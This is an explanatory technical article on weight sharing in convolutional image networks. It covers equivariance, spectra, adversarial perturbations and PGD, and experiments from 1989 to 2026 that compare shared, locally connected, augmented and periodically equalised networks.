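# Weight sharing in convolutional networks: what it contributes to learning and how it shapes adversarial perturbations

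## Convolution, weight sharing and adversarial perturbations explained

A convolutional neural network is a neural network, used mostly on images, in which a layer applies one small set of weights at every position of its input. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes this operation as scanning the image with a single neuron that covers a 5 by 5 patch at a time and storing its response to each patch in a grid called the feature map. The operation combines two design choices. Locality means each unit reads only a small neighbourhood of the input, whose width is the kernel size. Weight sharing means the units at all positions use the same weights.

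A locally connected layer has the same small receptive fields (the patches of input that each unit receives) as a convolutional layer, but separate weights at each position. Comparing the two therefore separates the effect of weight sharing from that of locality. Researchers have used this comparison to learn how sharing affects accuracy, the amount of data a network needs, and adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer.

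### One layer, three matrices

A unit in any of these layers computes a weighted sum of input values, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Set the constant and the nonlinear function aside, and the layer is a matrix multiplication, $z = Wx$. Here $x$ is the image as a list of numbers, $z$ is the list of outputs, and row $i$ of $W$ holds the weights of unit $i$. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, put the difference between the layer types into the indices of the weights:

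$$z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j \;\;\text{(fully or locally connected)},\qquad z_i=\sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j \;\;\text{(convolutional)}.$$

In a fully connected layer any $w_{ij}$ may differ from zero. In a locally connected layer $w_{ij}$ is zero unless input $j$ lies close to unit $i$. A convolutional layer with a small kernel has the same zeros, and its remaining weights depend only on the offset $i-j$. For a signal of four samples and a kernel of width three, the matrices (fully connected, locally connected, convolutional) are

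$$
\begin{pmatrix} w_{11}&w_{12}&w_{13}&w_{14}\\ w_{21}&w_{22}&w_{23}&w_{24}\\ w_{31}&w_{32}&w_{33}&w_{34}\\ w_{41}&w_{42}&w_{43}&w_{44}\end{pmatrix}
\quad
\begin{pmatrix} w_{11}&w_{12}&0&0\\ w_{21}&w_{22}&w_{23}&0\\ 0&w_{32}&w_{33}&w_{34}\\ 0&0&w_{43}&w_{44}\end{pmatrix}
\quad
\begin{pmatrix} w_{0}&w_{-1}&0&0\\ w_{1}&w_{0}&w_{-1}&0\\ 0&w_{1}&w_{0}&w_{-1}\\ 0&0&w_{1}&w_{0}\end{pmatrix}
$$

with 16, 10 and 3 free numbers. The zeros come from locality and the repetition from sharing. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019) makes the same point about whole networks: a convolutional network is a special case of a locally connected one, which is a special case of a fully connected one. So a network without sharing can compute anything that its convolutional counterpart can. Whether training leads it there is a separate matter.

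A Toeplitz matrix is constant along each diagonal. Pixels have two coordinates, so the convolution matrix for images consists of blocks in a Toeplitz arrangement, and each block is itself Toeplitz. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) gives this doubly-block form, in which every kernel weight appears in many rows.

A layer can share weights without being local. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, starts from a dense 8 by 8 matrix with 64 free weights. Making each diagonal constant reduces these to 15, one for each offset from −7 to 7. The result is a full-kernel convolution, since its kernel spans the whole signal. Also limiting connections to immediate neighbours leaves 3 weights and gives a local-kernel convolution.

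At a realistic size the numbers drift far apart. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 numbers, and a layer with 3 by 3 kernels and 32 output channels (32 feature maps, each with its own kernel). As in the set-up of *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020), the kernel moves one pixel at a time and the output keeps the height and width of the input, which takes a border of zeros, called padding, around the image. The layer then has 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 outputs. With locality, each output depends on 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 input numbers. Leaving out biases, the weights come to:

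| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 27 × 32 | 864 |
| Locally connected | 27 × 32 × 1,024 positions | 884,736 |
| Fully connected | 3,072 × 32,768 | 100,663,296 |

Locality reduces the fully connected layer's number of weights by a factor of about 114, and sharing reduces what is left by a factor of 1,024, the number of positions. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) gives the second ratio in general form: with $P$ positions, the locally connected network has $P$ times as many trainable weights as the convolutional one. (Of the locally connected layer's 884,736 weights, 36,480 only ever multiply padding zeros.) Both layers perform the same number of multiplications on an image, so sharing reduces storage and the number of free parameters but not the arithmetic. If the image's height and width double,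 the convolutional layer still has 864 weights, while the locally connected layer has four times as many as before.

Sharing also changes what a training step does. Networks train by gradient descent: for each weight, the algorithm computes how the loss $L$, a number that measures the error, would respond to a small change in that weight, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The two gradients are

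$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j \;\;\text{(locally connected)},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{a}}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_{i-a}\;\;\text{(convolutional)}.$$

A shared weight's gradient is the sum of the gradients from every position where the weight is used. Princeton University's *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of course notes, describes this as pooling the gradient over all copies. In the layer above, one image contributes 1,024 terms to the gradient of each shared weight and one term to that of each unshared weight. If the units of a locally connected layer start with identical weights, the first training step will generally make them differ, because each unit receives a different patch and a different error signal.

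### Equivariance and shift invariance

Move the input of a convolutional layer three pixels to the right, and its feature maps move three pixels to the right as well. This property is equivariance. Shift invariance is a property of a network's final answer: move the input and the answer stays as it was. With $T_v$ for the operation that moves an image $X$ by an offset $v$, Dive into Deep Learning writes them as

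$$f(T_vX)=T_vf(X)\;\;\text{(equivariance)},\qquad f(T_vX)=f(X)\;\;\text{(invariance)}.$$

Weight sharing is sufficient for translation equivariance and, in a linear layer, also necessary. If the input is 1 at sample $k$ and 0 everywhere else, the output is column $k$ of $W$. Moving the 1 to sample $k+1$ gives column $k+1$. In an equivariant layer, the output must shift with the input, so each column is the previous one moved down a row and the diagonals of $W$ are constant. Weiler's *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* states the general theorem that every translation-equivariant linear map between feature maps is a convolution.

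A feature map still records where a pattern occurred. If the next layer is fully connected, with a separate weight for every location in the map, a shifted map will usually lead to a different answer. Taking a global average over positions turns equivariance into shift invariance. Shifting the image rearranges the numbers in the map but doesn't change their average, provided the image wraps round at its edges so that nothing is lost. Mori and Weber's model achieves the same invariance with wrap-around edges and a sum over positions. If the same sum follows a locally connected layer, invariance generally fails, because after the shift a different detector, with different weights, processes the pattern.

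Translation invariance is a drawback when the task depends on position. Dive into Deep Learning gives an exercise in which an image shows one digit in one of nine cells, and the task is to name the cell. A convolutional network that ends in a global average cannot solve it, because averaging discards the digit's position.

Real networks are only approximately equivariant because of padding and stride. Near the border, the kernel overlaps the added zeros, and a shift can push part of an object out of the frame. Stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between outputs. For an input of width $W$, a kernel of width $K$, padding $P$ and stride $S$, Princeton University gives the output width as $\lfloor (W-K+2P)/S\rfloor+1$. This is 32 for the layer above, and would be 16 with a stride of 2. At stride 2, a shift of two pixels moves the output by one place, but a shift of one pixel would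 have to move it by half a place, which is impossible. For example, keeping every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives all ones, but shifting the row by one pixel first gives all zeros. The average changes from 1 to 0, so shift invariance is lost too. Pooling layers, which replace each small window of a feature map with its maximum or average, often have a stride of 2 and the same problem.

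### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Picture two images of 32 by 32 pixels with vertical stripes. In the first, brightness rises and falls once, smoothly, across the whole width. In the second, light and dark columns alternate pixel by pixel, which makes 16 cycles across the width, the most that the grid allows. The number of cycles per image width is the pattern's spatial frequency. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of stripe patterns, slow and fast, in all the orientations that the grid permits. For an image with $N$ by $N$ pixels $x_{m,n}$, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, give it as

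$$\hat{x}_{u,v}=\sum_{m,n}\big(\cos\theta-\mathrm{i}\,\sin\theta\big)\,x_{m,n},\qquad \theta=\frac{2\pi}{N}\,(um+vn),$$

where the sum runs over all pixels, with rows $m$ and columns $n$ numbered from 0, $\mathrm{i}$ is the square root of −1, $u$ counts cycles down the image and $v$ counts cycles across it. Each coefficient is a complex number: its magnitude measures how strong that stripe pattern is in the image, and its angle tells where the light stripes fall.

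For the slow pattern, $x_{m,n}=\cos(2\pi n/32)$, the sum is zero at every frequency except $(0,1)$ and its mirror $(0,31)$, where it equals 512. The mirror adds no information, because each coefficient of a real-valued image determines its mirror. For the fast pattern, with values $+1$ and $-1$ in alternate columns, the only nonzero coefficient is 1,024, at $(0,16)$. By contrast, a single bright pixel on a black background has coefficients of the same magnitude at every frequency.

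The energy of an image is the sum of its squared pixel values, which equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of the squared magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients. The image's spectrum is the distribution of this energy across frequencies. Filters and perturbations are also arrays of numbers, so they have spectra too. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a spectrum with one number, the half-power frequency $f_{50}$, below which half of the energy lies. Natural images are strongly correlated across space, so low frequencies dominate their spectra. The Fourier description also suits shared weights, because a convolution that wraps around at the edges acts on each frequency separately.

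### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an input $x$, chosen so that the network gives a different answer for $x+\delta$ than for $x$. Two limits on its size are standard. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ limit caps the length of the whole perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Tsuzuku and Sato allow $\ell_\infty$ changes of 10/255 on some datasets, about 4% of the range. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image change by that much, the $\ell_2$ length is about 2.17. An $\ell_2$ limit of 2.17 would also let an attacker change four of those values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched. The squared $\ell_2$ length is the perturbation's energy, so an $\ell_2$ limit caps the total energy but does not restrict which frequencies it occupies.

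A linear model shows where adversarial perturbations come from. Suppose the score for a class is $\beta\cdot x$, with one weight in $\beta$ for each pixel value. The perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ that lowers the score most points opposite to the weights, $\delta=-\epsilon\beta/\lVert\beta\rVert_2$. It is a scaled copy of $\beta$, so it has the same relative spectrum. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the most damaging perturbation is $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta)$, which changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$. A network of several linear layers also reduces to a single vector $\beta$, the product of its weight matrices, called its end-to-end weights. For nonlinear networks, Caro and colleagues approximate $\beta$ with the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which differs from image to image.

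That gradient also drives the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value and takes a small step that raises it. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker projects the perturbation back: under an $\ell_\infty$ limit by clipping each change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, under an $\ell_2$ limit by shrinking $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$. Then the cycle repeats, often for tens of steps. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, with step size $\alpha$, true label $t$ and $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the projection, one round is

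$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x+\delta,\,t)\big).$$

Training lowers the loss by changing the weights; PGD holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated type and size. The figure means little without both, since almost any network looks robust if $\epsilon$ is small enough. PGD can miss a harmful perturbation, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst perturbation within the limit.

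### Inductive bias and implicit bias

Many functions fit any finite set of training images. The one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which Mori and Weber define as the assumptions about the task built into the architecture and the training algorithm. Weight sharing is one such assumption. Le Cun and colleagues justified it by arguing that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts too.

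Implicit bias is the part of the inductive bias that comes from training. When a network has more weights than it needs to fit the data, the path gradient descent takes determines which solution it reaches. For example, suppose a model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. The weight pairs (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), the fitting pair with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, because every gradient is a multiple of the input and the weights can therefore only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2).

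We can instead write each weight as a square, $w=u^2$, start both values of $u$ at 0.01, and run gradient descent on the $u$'s in tiny steps. The data are the same and all four pairs remain available, but training ends near (0.02, 2.49). Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, so the second, whose input is twice as large, grows much faster and accounts for nearly all of the fit. Weight sharing can affect learning in two ways. It prevents a layer from representing some functions, and it changes the path gradient descent takes among the rest, because a step on one shared weight changes the layer at every position at once.

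## Networks trained with and without shared weights, 1989 to 2026

### From replicated detectors to LeCun's five networks

The idea of weight sharing came from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex of cats suggested that arrays of neurons perform the same simple operation, such as detecting an edge, at different places in the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron (1980), a layered network for recognising patterns, implemented this by using the same weights for units at different positions. This was already a break with biology because real neurons have no direct way to copy weights from one another, as Elsayed and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity*. The neocognitron's units learned by competing with one another, without gradient descent.

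Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained replicated detectors to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. They used backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss for every weight in a layered network. They added up the weight changes for all copies of a detector and changed every copy by the total, which is the same way gradients are summed for the shared weights of a convolutional layer.

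LeCun (1989) then compared five networks on handwritten digits. The data were tiny by any later standard: 120 digits, twelve of each kind, drawn with a mouse. Placing each drawing at four horizontal positions gave 480 black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, of which 320 served for training and 160 for testing. All five networks classified the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy differed a great deal:

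| Network | Hidden layers | Connections | Free weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | none | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | one, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | two, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | one convolutional, one locally connected | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | two convolutional | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

The free weights include biases, which LeCun did not share. Net-3 misclassified about 18 of the 160 test images, and Net-5 misclassified two or three. Locality alone raised test accuracy by only 1.5 points from Net-2 to Net-3, though it cut the number of weights by more than half.

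Sharing alone may not account for the other ten points. Net-3, Net-4 and Net-5 have nearly the same number of free weights, but Net-5 has four times as many connections as Net-3. Net-3's first hidden layer is one grid of 64 units, each with its own 3 by 3 patch of weights. Net-5 has two such grids, followed by four smaller grids where Net-3 has one. Sharing allowed these extra grids, or feature maps, without many more free weights, and some of the gain probably came from them. The data also favoured sharing. Each drawing occurs at four positions, and a random split will usually put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so a network did well if it could recognise a familiar drawing shifted by a pixel or two.

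Le Cun and colleagues used the same design to read postal codes on real mail, building a larger convolutional network with 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. It had a 1% error rate when it rejected about 9% of the digits as too uncertain.

Martin and Pittman, at the research company MCC in Austin, reached a rather different conclusion the same year. They trained networks on hand-printed digits from bank cheques and on letters that people wrote with a stylus. Given a large training set, their networks typically misclassified 4 to 5% of characters when they could reject none, and 1 to 2% when they could reject 10%. Neither the layout of the connections nor their number mattered much. They suggested that a large and representative training sample may matter more than anything else. The two findings are compatible if sharing matters most when examples are scarce, since LeCun had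 32 training images per digit. They don't establish how many images a network without sharing needs to match one with it, or whether it can do so at all on tasks harder than digits.

### Networks that gave up sharing on purpose

Some researchers dropped sharing for engineering reasons. If a layer runs on several machines, the copies of each shared weight must be synchronised, which takes time. Elsayed and colleagues note that the first massively parallel deep networks, from about 2009 to 2013, therefore used only locally connected layers. Other networks compromised by sharing weights among only some units. In a tiled network, such as the one Quoc Le and colleagues described in 2010, units a fixed number of pixels apart use the same weights, while their immediate neighbours use different ones.

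DeepFace, the face recognition network that Taigman and colleagues at Facebook published in 2014, used convolutional layers followed by locally connected layers, which don't share weights across positions. The system first aligned every face to a standard position, so a given patch of the image nearly always showed the same part of the face. This weakens the usual argument for sharing, because a filter tuned to the corner of an eye is of little use at the chin. Several other face recognition networks of the period also mixed the two kinds of layer, but later ones have generally gone back to convolution throughout.

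Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested whether learning rules that a brain might use, such as feedback alignment and target propagation, could replace backpropagation on demanding image tasks. Because weight sharing is also biologically implausible, they included locally connected networks, which don't share weights. Elsayed and colleagues report that convolutional networks were more accurate across these datasets. Pogodin and colleagues' reading of the literature is slightly more favorable to locally connected networks, which they say keep up in shallow architectures but fall behind with large networks and hard tasks.

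A locally connected network has enough capacity, so the deficit comes from what it learns from a finite set of images. Three groups then tried to make up the deficit without full weight sharing.

### Translated training images in place of sharing

An unshared network might learn to recognise a pattern anywhere in an image if it saw each image at many positions. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, tried this on the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes). They built each network in two versions, one with three convolutional layers and one with three locally connected layers, both followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and a classifier.

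During training, each image moved horizontally and vertically by random amounts up to a set fraction of its width and height, and the nearest pixels filled the space left behind. Ott and colleagues trained both versions at eleven settings, from no movement to 99%. They measured accuracy on held-out images in their original position and again with random shifts of up to 25%. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, as median accuracy over five splits of the data:

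| Largest shift in training | Shared, original position | Unshared, original position | Shared, shifted | Unshared, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 44.5% | 43.3% |
| 10% | 74.9% | 72.4% | 59.9% | 56.1% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 70.5% | 65.3% |
| 30% | 77.4% | 72.0% | 73.9% | 68.4% |
| 40% | 76.9% | 70.5% | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| 60% | 73.4% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| 99% | 66.9% | 59.9% | 65.3% | 58.3% |

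Training on translated images at a setting of 20% raised the unshared network's score by more than eight points on images in their original position, and it scored well above a convolutional network trained without shifted images. At 40%, the unshared network also lost little when the test images were shifted, so it had learned approximate shift invariance from examples.

On CIFAR-10, unshared networks trained on translated data did not match standard ones, although the abstract states that they do when the data is suitably translated. Translation improved both networks, but it improved the convolutional one more, and the gap on images in their original position grew from 2.4 points without translation to more than 7 points at 60%. With each network at its own best setting, the gap was 4.3 points. The results were much closer on MNIST, at 99.31% against 99.19% for the 10% setting, but the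 convolutional network still led on the original images at every setting.

The unshared network did worse at the enlarged task even on its training images, so overfitting, in which a network fits its training images but fails on new ones, cannot explain most of the remaining gap. With shifts of up to 40%, accuracy on the shifted training images was 77.5% for the shared network and 72.5% for the unshared one, in both cases close to the accuracy on new images. A likely reason for the difference is that each detector in the unshared network still learns only from its own patch.

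The column of shifted test images also shows that the convolutional layers alone provided little robustness to translation. Without translated images in training, the accuracy of both versions fell to about 44% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and about 37% on shifted digits. A fully connected layer follows the feature maps, so their equivariance doesn't carry through to the final answer. Replacing that layer with global averaging would probably have given weight sharing a larger advantage on shifted images.

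Ott and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between the learned weights of units one position apart and four positions apart in the locally connected layers of the MNIST network. The weights drifted apart during training on untranslated images. When the training images were translated, the weights moved closer together, more so for larger shifts and for nearer neighbours, so the networks learned something like weight sharing from the data. Rotating the images did not bring the weights closer together, and adding noise did so only at the highest levels. Neither rotation nor noise made the networks tolerant of shifts.

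When Ott and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, the unshared network was, surprisingly, more accurate than the shared one on clean images at every noise level, for example 55.1% against 51.1% at a medium level. With noise only in a five-pixel border, the unshared network also became more accurate once the noise was strong enough. A plausible explanation for the border result is that a network with separate weights at each position can learn to ignore the border, while a shared filter has to treat it like the rest of the image.

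They also tested what the two networks rely on by swapping the upper right and lower left quarters of MNIST digits. The convolutional network still classified nearly half of the scrambled digits correctly. The network without shared weights did nearly 20% worse, which fits the idea that its features are tied to particular positions and that it depends more on a digit's overall arrangement.

A 2020 version of *Learning in the Machine* (Ott, Linstead and colleagues) reports a stronger headline result on CIFAR-10, with 77% accuracy for the unshared network and 70% for the convolutional one. But only the unshared network trained with translated images, which multiplied the number of distinct training images by 81, from 50,000 to 4,050,000. On the original 50,000, the unshared network reached 67.8% and the convolutional one 70.3%, a difference close to the one in the 2019 version. The unshared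 network also had 21.7 million parameters, compared with 6.4 million for the convolutional one. The headline result is therefore evidence for the value of translated data, but little evidence about weight sharing.

### Filters that vary gradually across the image

Perhaps full sharing and no sharing are both poor choices. A photograph of a landscape has sky at the top and ground at the bottom, and a network might do best with one set of filters for each region. Elsayed and colleagues built a layer that can be set anywhere between the two extremes. It learns $K$ banks of filters $F^{(1)},\dots,F^{(K)}$, where a bank holds the kernels for all output channels, and mixes them afresh at each position $(i,j)$:

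$$F^{(i,j)}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w^{(k)}_{i,j}\,F^{(k)}.$$

The mixing weights $w$ are positive and add up to 1 at every position. To save parameters, each weight is computed from one learned number for its row and one for its column. The layer is called low-rank because the filter at every position is a combination of the same few filters. With rank $K=1$, it is a convolution with an added bias that can differ between positions. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, $K$ would have to be 1,024 for the layer to be as flexible as a locally connected one. The experiments used ranks of 30 or less.

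The test network had three layers of 3 by 3 kernels with 64 channels each, then a global average and a linear classifier. Elsayed and colleagues used no augmentation, trained every variant from ten random starting points, and chose $K$ on separate validation images. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used CelebA, a collection of roughly aligned celebrity faces, with the task of classifying gender. They replaced one layer at a time. The table gives mean accuracy in percent:

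| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution in all layers | 98.84 | 78.80 | 96.66 |
| Locally connected first layer | 98.74 | 62.54 | 96.32 |
| Locally connected second layer | 98.72 | 69.29 | 97.19 |
| Locally connected third layer | 99.10 | 71.86 | 97.31 |
| Low-rank third layer | 99.51 | 82.70 | 97.73 |
| Wider convolutional third layer | 99.10 | 82.40 | 97.20 |

Removing weight sharing from a single layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 16 points, with the largest drop for the first layer, which operates on the raw pixels. On the aligned faces, a locally connected second or third layer did better than a convolutional one, though by less than a point. This is consistent with the reasoning behind DeepFace and its use of convolution in the early layers.

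The low-rank layer beat both extremes on all three datasets. Some of that improvement needed no change in the filters. On CIFAR-10, a position-dependent bias in the first layer raised accuracy from 78.80% to 80.94%, the same accuracy as a low-rank first layer. CoordConv, which adds the coordinates of each pixel to the input, reached 81.29%. In the third layer, varying the filters raised accuracy by 2.8 points more than a position-dependent bias did.

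The best value of $K$ was lowest on CIFAR-10, where objects are only weakly centred, and highest on CelebA. Elsayed and colleagues also tried a version in which a small extra network chooses the mixing weights for each image. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 84.91% but was slightly worse than fixed mixing weights on the aligned faces. When they placed the faces at random positions in a larger frame, position predicted the content less well, and accuracy with fixed mixing weights fell. The image-dependent version lost little accuracy because its filters moved with the face.

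The advantage of varying filters is less clear when the networks compared have the same number of parameters. The low-rank layer has about $K$ times the parameters of a convolution, so Elsayed and colleagues widened the convolutional layer until the counts matched. The difference on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.3 points, while varying filters still did better on the digits and faces by 0.4 to 0.5 points. They also tested ResNet-50, a standard deep convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Replacing all its 3 by 3 convolutions with low-rank layers raised accuracy from 76.93% to 77.08%, or to 77.80% with image-dependent mixing. A convolutional network with the same number of parameters reached 78.54%. On ImageNet, then, using the extra parameters for more shared filters improved accuracy more than using them to let filters vary with position.

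### Equalising the weights from time to time

Pogodin and colleagues suggested that if neurons in the brain cannot share weights continuously, they might occasionally equalize them. Their scheme alternates ordinary training, in which the weights of a locally connected layer drift apart, with a sleep phase that pulls them back to a common value.

In the sleep phase, lateral connections (links between neurons of the same layer) feed an identical input $x$ to a group of $N$ neurons whose weights ought to agree. Neuron $i$ responds with $z_i$ and changes its weights $w_i$ by

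$$\Delta w_i\;\propto\;-\Big(z_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}z_j\Big)\,x\;-\;\gamma\,\big(w_i-w_i^{\text{init}}\big).$$

A neuron that responds more strongly than the group average lowers its weights on the active inputs, and one that responds more weakly raises them. Repeating this over enough different inputs removes the differences between the neurons' weights. The last term, with a small constant $\gamma$, holds the weights near their values at the start of the phase, so the group settles near its old average. In simulations with 100 neurons, the weights became nearly identical within a few hundred steps. Each neuron needs only its own input and response plus the group's average response, which a single inhibitory neuron could deliver.

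The result is not quite a convolution, because the lateral connections can give identical input only to neurons spaced one kernel width apart. With 3 by 3 kernels, the neurons of a channel therefore fall into nine interleaved groups, each sharing its own kernel, as in the tiled networks of 2010. The layer is equivariant to shifts of three pixels but not to shifts of one.

For the main experiments, Pogodin and colleagues skipped the simulated sleep and directly set each weight to its group mean. They compared three regimes: a plain locally connected network, one that saw 16 differently translated copies of each image within a batch (the set of images used for one training step), and networks that equalised their weights after every 1, 10 or 100 batches. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The networks were residual networks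 of 20 layers for the small datasets and of 18 layers, at half the usual width, for ImageNet. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3 | 59.2 | 38.6 | 63.5 |
| Locally connected | 80.9 | 49.8 | 29.6 | 46.7 |
| with 16 translated copies | 85.0 | 55.9 | 34.0 | not run |
| equalised every 100 batches | 82.0 | 52.8 | 37.1 | 54.5 |
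| equalised every 10 batches | 85.1 | 55.7 | 37.4 | 59.3 |
| equalised every batch | 87.4 | 58.7 | 41.6 | 61.7 |

Without equalising, the locally connected network trailed by 7 to 9 points on the small datasets and by 16.8 points on ImageNet. Equalising every ten batches (5,120 images on the small datasets and 2,560 on ImageNet) cut the ImageNet gap to 4.2 points. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, and the others are averages over five runs.

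Equalising after every batch even beat convolution on TinyImageNet, 41.6% to 38.6%. Nine kernels per channel may suit this task better than one, an idea similar to the one behind the low-rank layer. But the advantage was only one percentage point in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked choices and is a steadier measure with 200 classes. Pogodin and colleagues don't emphasise the result, and they consider a sleep phase after every batch too frequent to be realistic.

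All the networks in the table, including the convolutional ones, trained on randomly shifted images. Longer training did not provide the same benefit as the extra copies. Locally connected networks that trained four to eight times as long, at a lower learning rate, barely matched the ordinary run.

### Locality without sharing, and models of visual cortex

Behnam Neyshabur, in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), started with fully connected networks. He added a sparsity penalty to training, which pushes each weight towards zero unless the weight reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. The surviving weights of a unit clustered in a small region of the image, forming a local filter. Such a penalty can therefore produce the zeros of a locally connected weight matrix, but nothing in it makes weights at different positions equal, so it provides locality without weight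 sharing. Pogodin and colleagues count this among the cases of shallow networks in which locally connected layers do as well as convolutional ones.

Apart from questions of accuracy, networks without weight sharing appeal to neuroscientists because they can model the layout of visual cortex, where what a neuron responds to varies with its position and neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. A convolutional layer cannot develop such a map because it repeats the same detectors everywhere. Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a topographic network, whose units have positions on a sheet, without weight sharing. *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) describes the training as rewarding similar weights in immediately neighbouring units. The network reproduced spatial biases of the visual system, such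 as different preferences at the centre and the periphery of the visual field.

The neighbour rule amounts to a mild, local form of sharing. Truong and Hasson write out a version of it for their own networks, in which the total loss is

$$L_{\text{joint}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{spatial}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{spatial}}$ is the average Euclidean distance between the weights of adjacent units, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours similar weights. Adjacent units end up nearly alike, but small differences can add up across the sheet, so units at opposite ends may specialise in different things. Truong and Hasson found that this rule improves robustness to noise, but they applied it only to a later layer of 121 units. Their result does not test the effect of removing weight sharing, because their networks keep ordinary convolutional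 layers.

Pogodin and colleagues submitted their ImageNet networks to Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares a network's internal responses with recordings from several areas of the primate visual system, and its answers with primate behaviour. The plain locally connected network had the best score of the five for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, at 0.542 compared with 0.493 for the convolutional network. It scored lower than the convolutional network for the later areas and for behaviour (0.108 against 0.148), and was 16.8 points less accurate on ImageNet. The network that equalised its weights every ten batches scored higher than the convolutional network on every component, with 0.216 for behaviour, and its average was 0.385 against 0.357. Unshared weights may therefore model early vision better, though each result comes from a single network. The plain network's lower scores for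 later areas and behaviour may largely reflect its poor object recognition, since Brain-Score tends to rise with ImageNet accuracy.

### What data, augmentation and equalising can replace

Martin and Pittman's view that enough data makes the architecture unimportant holds up fairly well for digits but has not held for photographs. On MNIST, which has tens of thousands of training images, Ott and colleagues and Elsayed and colleagues found differences of a few tenths of a point between networks with and without shared weights. The gap that Pogodin and colleagues found was more than twice as large on ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, as on CIFAR-10, with 50,000. The amount of data is not the only difference between the two, because ImageNet also has larger images and more classes, and the number of unshared weights grows with image size. None of these experiments varied the number of distinct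 photographs over a wide range while keeping the task and network fixed. The theorems on sample complexity published from 2017 onwards directly address the effect of the amount of data, but for simplified tasks.

Training on translated copies of each image can partly replace weight sharing. In Pogodin and colleagues' experiments, 16 copies of each image recovered between half and two-thirds of the accuracy lost without sharing. Going from 8 copies to 16 added only 1.0 to 1.6 points, so recovering the rest this way would take much more computation, if it is possible at all. They didn't try this on ImageNet because the run would have taken almost three months on their hardware. Convolutional networks also benefit from translated images, so augmentation is not a reason to give up weight sharing where it is available.

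Occasional equalising does more for large images, and at intervals of ten batches it recovered three-quarters of the performance lost on ImageNet. It imposes the same constraint as weight sharing, but less often. Someone, or in the brain some developmental process, still has to determine in advance which weights to equalise, and the scheme depends on precise lateral connections for that. The faster the weights drift apart, the more often they must be equalised. Pogodin and colleagues expect that a lower learning rate and longer training would allow longer intervals, but they did not test this on ImageNet.

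The architectures that replaced convolution in much of computer vision also share weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them, so it drops strict locality. But it still processes every patch with the same weights, as Pogodin and colleagues point out.

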